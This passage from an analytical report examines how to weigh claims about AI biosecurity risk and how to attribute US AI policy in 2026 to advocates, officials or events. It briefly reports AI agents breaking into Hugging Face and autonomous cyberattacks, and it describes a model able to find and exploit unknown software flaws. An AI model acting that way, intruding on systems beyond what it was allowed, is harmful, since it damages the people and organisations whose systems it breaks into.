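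2. Find the comparison group. The novices with AI did four times as well as novices with the internet, which is the right comparison for this question. If a report has no comparison group, as with the class exercise of 2023, it can show that something is possible but not how much AI adds. If a company compares its model with a rival's, the result shows only whether its own model is worse.

3. Find out what the speaker gains. Some of the study's researchers worked at Scale AI, which sells testing services to AI developers. Others worked at SecureBio, a nonprofit that tries to prevent engineered pandemics. Both have more to do if the danger is real. Kevin Esvelt, who helped found SecureBio, also helped write up the 2023 class exercise, so the two warnings are not fully independent. Reassuring results need the same check. The consultancy Nemesys Insights worked on both Amazon's and Reflection's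 studies, and an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, helped pay for the laboratory trial.

4. Read the strongest critic. For this claim, the best criticism is the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, in which AI made no clear difference to the number of novices who finished. The critic's work needs checking as well, and this trial was too small to rule out a modest benefit. If the adviser can't name a serious critic, the office should ask someone from the other side of the debate to suggest one.

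5. Ask what would prove the claim wrong. A good answer names a test, a result and a date. Someone who believes that AI gives novices dangerous laboratory skills could agree to change their mind if a larger trial with current models again found little difference. Someone who believes the danger is exaggerated could say what success rate would worry them. Parry and colleagues asked their forecasters this kind of question. If a quarter of the novices with AI succeeded in a future trial and only 5 percent of those without it, the median forecaster would roughly double their estimate of the risk of a major outbreak.

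## Measuring whether outsiders changed policy

The quality of an outside group's argument does not show whether the argument changed policy. Donors who pay for advocacy and officials who suspect undue influence both need to know how much a particular group contributed to a decision. Attribution is difficult partly because the people who know most about a decision often have reasons to misdescribe it.

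Campaign groups claim credit because their donors expect results, and officials like to say that they decided on the merits. On 21 May 2026, President Trump called off the signing of an executive order on AI, telling reporters that he disliked parts of it and didn't want to endanger America's lead over China. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, his former AI adviser, had phoned that morning to object. Trump may have sincerely agreed with Sacks, but his explanation didn't reveal the call.

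Several groups often give the same advice, and a minister may act because they agree. Any division of the credit among them would then be arbitrary. Other causes also coincide with the advice. Hindustan Times reported that dozens of members of Congress were promoting AI proposals in September 2026. Jacob Coxon had just resigned from Anthropic, AI agents had broken into Hugging Face that summer, and the midterm elections were two months away. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) emphasises the cyber incidents, but nobody can say how many proposals there would have been without the resignation or the election.

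### Five results that groups confuse

Meetings, statements and bills are different kinds of results, but advocacy groups often report them together, as though enough meetings would add up to a statement and enough statements to a bill.

| Result | What it shows | Why it may not matter |
|---|---|---|
| **Meeting** | An official gave the group some time | Officials are polite to many visitors |
| **Public statement** | A politician accepts being linked to a view | Speaking costs little and commits nobody to a vote |
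| **Bill** | A legislator has put forward a text | Most bills die |
| **Enacted rule** | A government has created a duty or a power | The rule may be voluntary, or nobody may enforce it |
| **Changed company conduct** | A company does something new | The company may have planned it anyway |

ControlAI's 125 British signatures are public statements. When ControlAI's campaign began, Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, was the only sitting legislator in the world who had signed a statement on extinction risk, according to lgonza. He has since gone further and introduced the AI Kill Switch Act with the Republican Nathaniel Moran. The bill would require frontier companies to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their models in an emergency, according to *AI models are escaping their cages*, from Lieu's office. Moran has a separate bill that would give developers seven days to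 report dangerous capabilities and safety incidents to the Commerce Department.

Lieu's computer science degree and early interest in AI could explain both his signature and the bill, so the signature may not have led to the bill. Congress has not passed either bill.

Rules and company conduct can also change separately. Many companies were writing safety plans before California's SB 53 required them. Anthropic limited access to its Mythos model in April 2026, although no law required it to.

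### Ways to test a claim of influence

Researchers can use process tracing to follow a decision step by step through dated documents and interviews. The political scientist Stephen Van Evera distinguished several tests for this evidence. A claim must pass a "hoop test" to remain plausible. For example, if a think tank says it inspired a rule, its proposal must be older than the rule, and somebody involved must have seen it. Passing proves little, because other groups may pass too. A "smoking gun" is evidence that would be hard to explain if the claim were false, such as an email in which an official asks the think tank for a clause that then appears in the draft.

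Conclusive evidence that outsiders changed a policy is rare, but its absence doesn't disprove a claim of influence, because many of the relevant documents are secret. American agencies must release many records on request but can withhold their internal deliberations. White House papers normally stay closed for at least five years after a president leaves office.

Another method is to compare similar places, only some of which had the campaign, but fair comparisons are hard to find, as ControlAI's work abroad shows. Its one staff member in Canada met 100 lawmakers in about nine months, and parliamentary hearings on superintelligence followed. Over a similar period, the equivalent of 1.2 staff in the United States briefed 18 members of Congress and staff from more than 90 offices. But Canada has no frontier company as large as the American ones lobbying against rules, and its Parliament had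 no AI bill before it, so a difference in results would be weak evidence of the briefings' effect. Comparing campaigns with each other is also difficult if they all did fairly well, as lgonza's eight did.

Random selection would make a comparison much more convincing. In an experiment in New Hampshire, the political scientist Daniel Bergan worked with advocacy groups to email randomly chosen state legislators about a smoke-free workplace bill. Those legislators were more likely to vote for the bill. ControlAI could similarly have chosen at random which MPs to contact first, then compared them with the rest before contacting anyone else. This would have shown whether briefings lead MPs to sign, but the effect of their signatures on legislation would still be unknown.

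Researchers can also compare the text of a rule with earlier proposals. Shared numbers, odd phrases or repeated mistakes are good evidence of copying, as with the state bills that reused California's thresholds. Copying doesn't show why the government wanted a rule, because officials who have already decided to act may borrow whatever text is available. The method is weakest for simple ideas, such as testing a model before release, which many people could have thought of independently.

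### Counting members of Congress

CeSIA, the French AI safety group, measures American politicians' attention to advanced AI with a tracker from the AI Policy Network, which lobbies Congress on the subject. By mid-2026, about 40 members of Congress had publicly discussed AGI or loss of control, up from a handful in early 2023. CeSIA says the number doubles roughly every 5.5 months.

Those figures do not fit together over the whole period. If the count rose from four to 40 in 40 months, it grew tenfold, which is about 3.3 doublings:

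doubling time = 40 / log₂(40/4) ≈ 12 months

Reading "a handful" as four makes little difference. Even if only one member had spoken by early 2023, the doubling time would be 7.5 months.

| | Doubling every 5.5 months | Doubling every 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Members in early 2023, counting back from 40 | 0.3 | 4 |
| Time to grow from 4 to 40 | 18 months | 40 months |
| When the count would pass all 535 members | Early 2028 | Spring 2030 |

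The faster rate could be right for a shorter period, if the number stayed near four until early 2025 and then rose quickly. Anyone who quotes the 5.5-month figure should therefore say when the count began and ended. *What Washington Says About AGI*, a count from January 2026, gives the faster rate some support. It found about 20 members who took AGI seriously, half the number the tracker showed a few months later. But it used a different definition. Its author had one AI model search for politicians' statements and another score them, and warned that the results were subjective and noisy.

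Neither rate can continue for long. At the faster rate, the count would pass the membership of Congress in under two years. The members easiest to interest have probably spoken already, and some of them will leave. In Britain, the Conservative Environment Network fell from more than 130 MPs at its peak to 49 after the 2024 election, by lgonza's figures.

A bigger problem is that politicians who talk about AGI may support opposite policies. In *What Washington Says About AGI*, the Republicans Rick Crawford and Brett Guthrie are among those who take AGI seriously, but their only concern is losing the race to China. A politician with that worry might vote to speed up development. CeSIA itself could name only about three members who were pushing strong measures against the risks by mid-2026.

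The AI Policy Network also helps to produce the statements it counts. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI*, from Rep. Min's office, identifies Mark Beall as the network's president of government affairs, and he also testifies to Congress. At one hearing, described in Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI*, Representative Jill Tokuda told him his testimony made clear that superintelligence was among the largest existential threats. Representative Dusty Johnson suspected that the witnesses had frightened many of the committee's members. These reactions are real, but one well-chosen witness can add several names to the tracker at a single hearing.

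Word counts will be even less reliable from now on. Compton (2026), in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, reports that federal agencies have been instructed since 29 September to use "Super Intelligence" as the preferred term for AI in general. A word count could therefore misclassify a member of Congress as worried about human extinction when they were only using the official term for a tax office's chatbot.

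Counting opinions instead of words doesn't fully solve the problem. NOTUS's *I Tried to Document How Every Member of Congress Feels About AI* sorted 256 members by their general attitude to AI and found a strikingly partisan split. The January count, however, had found that awareness of AGI was not partisan. Both findings could be right, since a member can dislike data centres without having thought about AGI. The NOTUS reporter emailed every member to check the classification, but only ten agreed to an interview and 38 more sent statements.

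### What the order of June 2026 requires

Trump signed a revised version of the cancelled order on 2 June 2026. The official text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gives duties to government agencies but none to AI companies.

Within 30 days, agencies had to start strengthening the government's cyber defences. The Treasury had to set up a clearinghouse where officials, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure could find and fix software flaws together. Within 60 days, agencies had to develop a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

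Agencies also had to design a voluntary scheme for companies. A developer can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", and help choose those partners. The order rules out using any of this to authorize compulsory licensing. It does not cover biological weapons or loss of control.

The executive order was enacted, but it may therefore not have changed what companies do. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* points out that Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic had already agreed to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation test their models before release. The order also doesn't cover models that a company uses only internally. The policy analyst Dave Kasten, quoted in Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, noted that Anthropic's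 staff had been using Mythos for about a month before the government knew of it.

### Rival explanations for the order

The most obvious cause of Trump's executive order on AI is the model Mythos, which Anthropic said could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. CBN's *Trump Signs an Executive Order that Invites Vetting of Top AI Models* reports that plans for the order followed the model's announcement in April, and that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell soon called Wall Street's chief executives to an urgent meeting about it. MeriTalk's *Trump Signs AI Executive Order Seeking Oversight of Frontier Models* says that by June, policymakers and security officials were increasingly citing Mythos as evidence of a new threat.

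Both the order's timing and its content fit this explanation. Its provisions on frontier models are about hacking, the ability Mythos had demonstrated. If general warnings from safety groups had been the main cause, the order would probably also have mentioned biological weapons or loss of control.

However, Mint's *Inside the White House tussle to sway Trump on AI* says a White House team had spent months negotiating more oversight before Trump cancelled the signing in May. Mythos had been public for less than two months by then, so either "months" is loose or some of the work began before Mythos was public. Dated early drafts would show which is right.

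Mythos also can't explain why the order survived the cancellation, since the model was just as dangerous on 21 May as on 2 June. Transformer credits three officials with reviving it: the Treasury secretary, Bessent; the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles; and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. According to Mint, Bessent feared that AI-led attacks could severely disrupt the banking system. The order's text supports this account, because it put the Treasury in charge of the clearinghouse even though most of the government's cyber expertise is in other departments. Bessent's concern about banks would explain that choice better than a general fear of AI would.

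Companies influenced the order in both directions. Anthropic built Mythos and chose to publicise its dangers, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, met Wiles some weeks before the cancelled signing, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal*. The White House consulted various industry executives on the draft. Others in the industry feared that voluntary reviews would become compulsory, and Sacks raised that concern with the president.

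Comparing the drafts shows how much the objectors gained at the end. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, found two notable changes. The government's early access fell from up to 90 days to up to 30, though some in the industry had wanted 14, and the commerce secretary was added to the consultations. The May draft already contained the ban on licensing, as Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* confirms. CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order* lists the ban among the terms of the weaker version, but that does not show that Sacks won it.

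Even well-informed people disagreed about who had won. Sacks called the shorter period "a game changer". Sean Cooksey of BGR, a former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, thought Sacks had won a delay but lost the larger fight. Dean Ball, another former White House adviser, saw a major win for the administration's safety faction. CSIS concluded that the people who want to accelerate AI were still in charge.

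They were using different baselines. The security officials won compared with no order at all. The industry gained 60 days compared with the May draft, and far more compared with the licensing system that Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, had floated that spring. Any claim of influence needs a baseline because it is a claim about what would have happened otherwise.

The evidence that outside experts and NGOs changed policy is weaker. Frazier and Rozenshtein note that the scheme for early access resembles a "kick the tires" period that Frazier and Ball had proposed in Lawfare, a publication on national security law. The proposal came first and appeared where officials could have read it, so the claim that it influenced the scheme passes a hoop test. But giving the government an early look at a model is a simple idea that officials could have thought of themselves, and Frazier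 has an interest in noticing the resemblance. Ball called the signed order a mistake and feared it would lead to licensing, so he, at least, doesn't regard it as his plan put into practice.

Steve Bannon and more than 60 other conservatives also wrote to Trump in May. They urged him to sign the order and asked for more government oversight, according to Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*. Frazier and Rozenshtein report that the signers wanted mandatory testing. Trump cancelled the signing days later, and the final order did not require testing. The letter may have helped the officials who revived the order by showing that part of Trump's coalition wanted action, but nobody has produced evidence that it did.

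### Did the groundwork matter?

The head of CeSIA, who has spent two years lobbying European governments, concedes that Mythos and the White House's meeting with Anthropic perhaps did more to raise political awareness of AI's cyber risks than all civil society groups combined. Transformer's *Trump's AI executive order was inevitable* goes further, arguing that sufficiently capable models force governments to respond whatever lobbyists do. It notes that Trump revoked President Biden's AI order on his first day back in office but signed one of his own 16 months later. Safety advocates had long predicted such a reversal, which supports their judgement but doesn't show that they caused it.

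The best evidence that earlier groundwork shaped the government's response is the existing system of tests. According to iTnews' *Trump administration to ask US AI firms to voluntarily submit models*, companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic had been submitting models to the Commerce Department's centre for a few years. Researchers outside government had argued for such tests and helped develop them, so officials in a hurry could extend an arrangement that companies already accepted.

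But the order gave the NSA the decisive judgement and the Commerce Department a consulting role. It also left out loss of control, on which safety groups had done some of their most distinctive work. If groundwork shaped the response, it was mostly by making voluntary testing familiar.

Europe provides a rough comparison. CeSIA's staff raised Mythos with ministers' advisers there and found that it helped them discuss cyberattacks but little else. Some advisers asked whether it was just hype, and CeSIA saw a stronger push for technological independence from America than for safety. Mythos therefore didn't lead to the same response everywhere, which counts against Transformer's claim of inevitability. But this doesn't show that groundwork made the difference, because Europe also had no Anthropic to negotiate with. CeSIA admits that it was too slow to use the opportunity.

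On present evidence, the order probably wouldn't have been issued without Mythos, and it would probably have been abandoned in May without Bessent and his allies. Industry objections help explain why it requires so little of companies. Outsiders may have influenced the form of the testing scheme, but the public record doesn't show how much.

### Failure and backfire

Even a voluntary proposal may suffer if officials associate it with safety advocates who fear extinction. One source explained the May cancellation to reporters by saying that Trump "just hates regulation" and that the order was "just something doomers wanted". The evidence is a single anonymous remark, and Sacks had other objections.

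The White House's main response to the warnings of September 2026 was also voluntary. Three weeks after Coxon's resignation, the White House announced an accord with technology companies, and the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

The most serious possible backfire is that early warnings about AI may have helped start the companies now building it. In 2023 Sam Altman wrote that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and was among the first to warn of an AI catastrophe, had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI, had gotten many people interested in AGI, and had helped DeepMind get funding. Altman may have enjoyed teasing a critic, and somebody would probably have built large AI companies anyway. But his remark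 is unusually direct evidence, since he was one of OpenAI's founders. Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, argues that raising awareness is most likely to backfire when advocates have no concrete proposal, because listeners then come up with their own response, which may be to build the technology first.

Claims that outsiders blocked a policy need checking as much as claims that they secured one. Many safety groups, including Americans for Responsible Innovation, opposed the first draft of the Great American AI Act in June 2026, although Transformer called it the most serious AI safety bill yet. If Congress passes nothing, supporters of the draft may blame those groups for the loss of a good law. But the bill might have stalled even if every safety group had supported it, because House Democrats didn't want to give Republicans a victory before the elections and Republican leaders were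 also sceptical.

Many failures go unrecorded. The Center for AI Policy, one of the few groups that lobbied Congress mainly on AI safety, lost its funding in 2025, and groups that close stop publishing impact reports. A donor who reads only the reports of surviving groups will overestimate how well advocacy works, and should ask each group which campaigns it abandoned.
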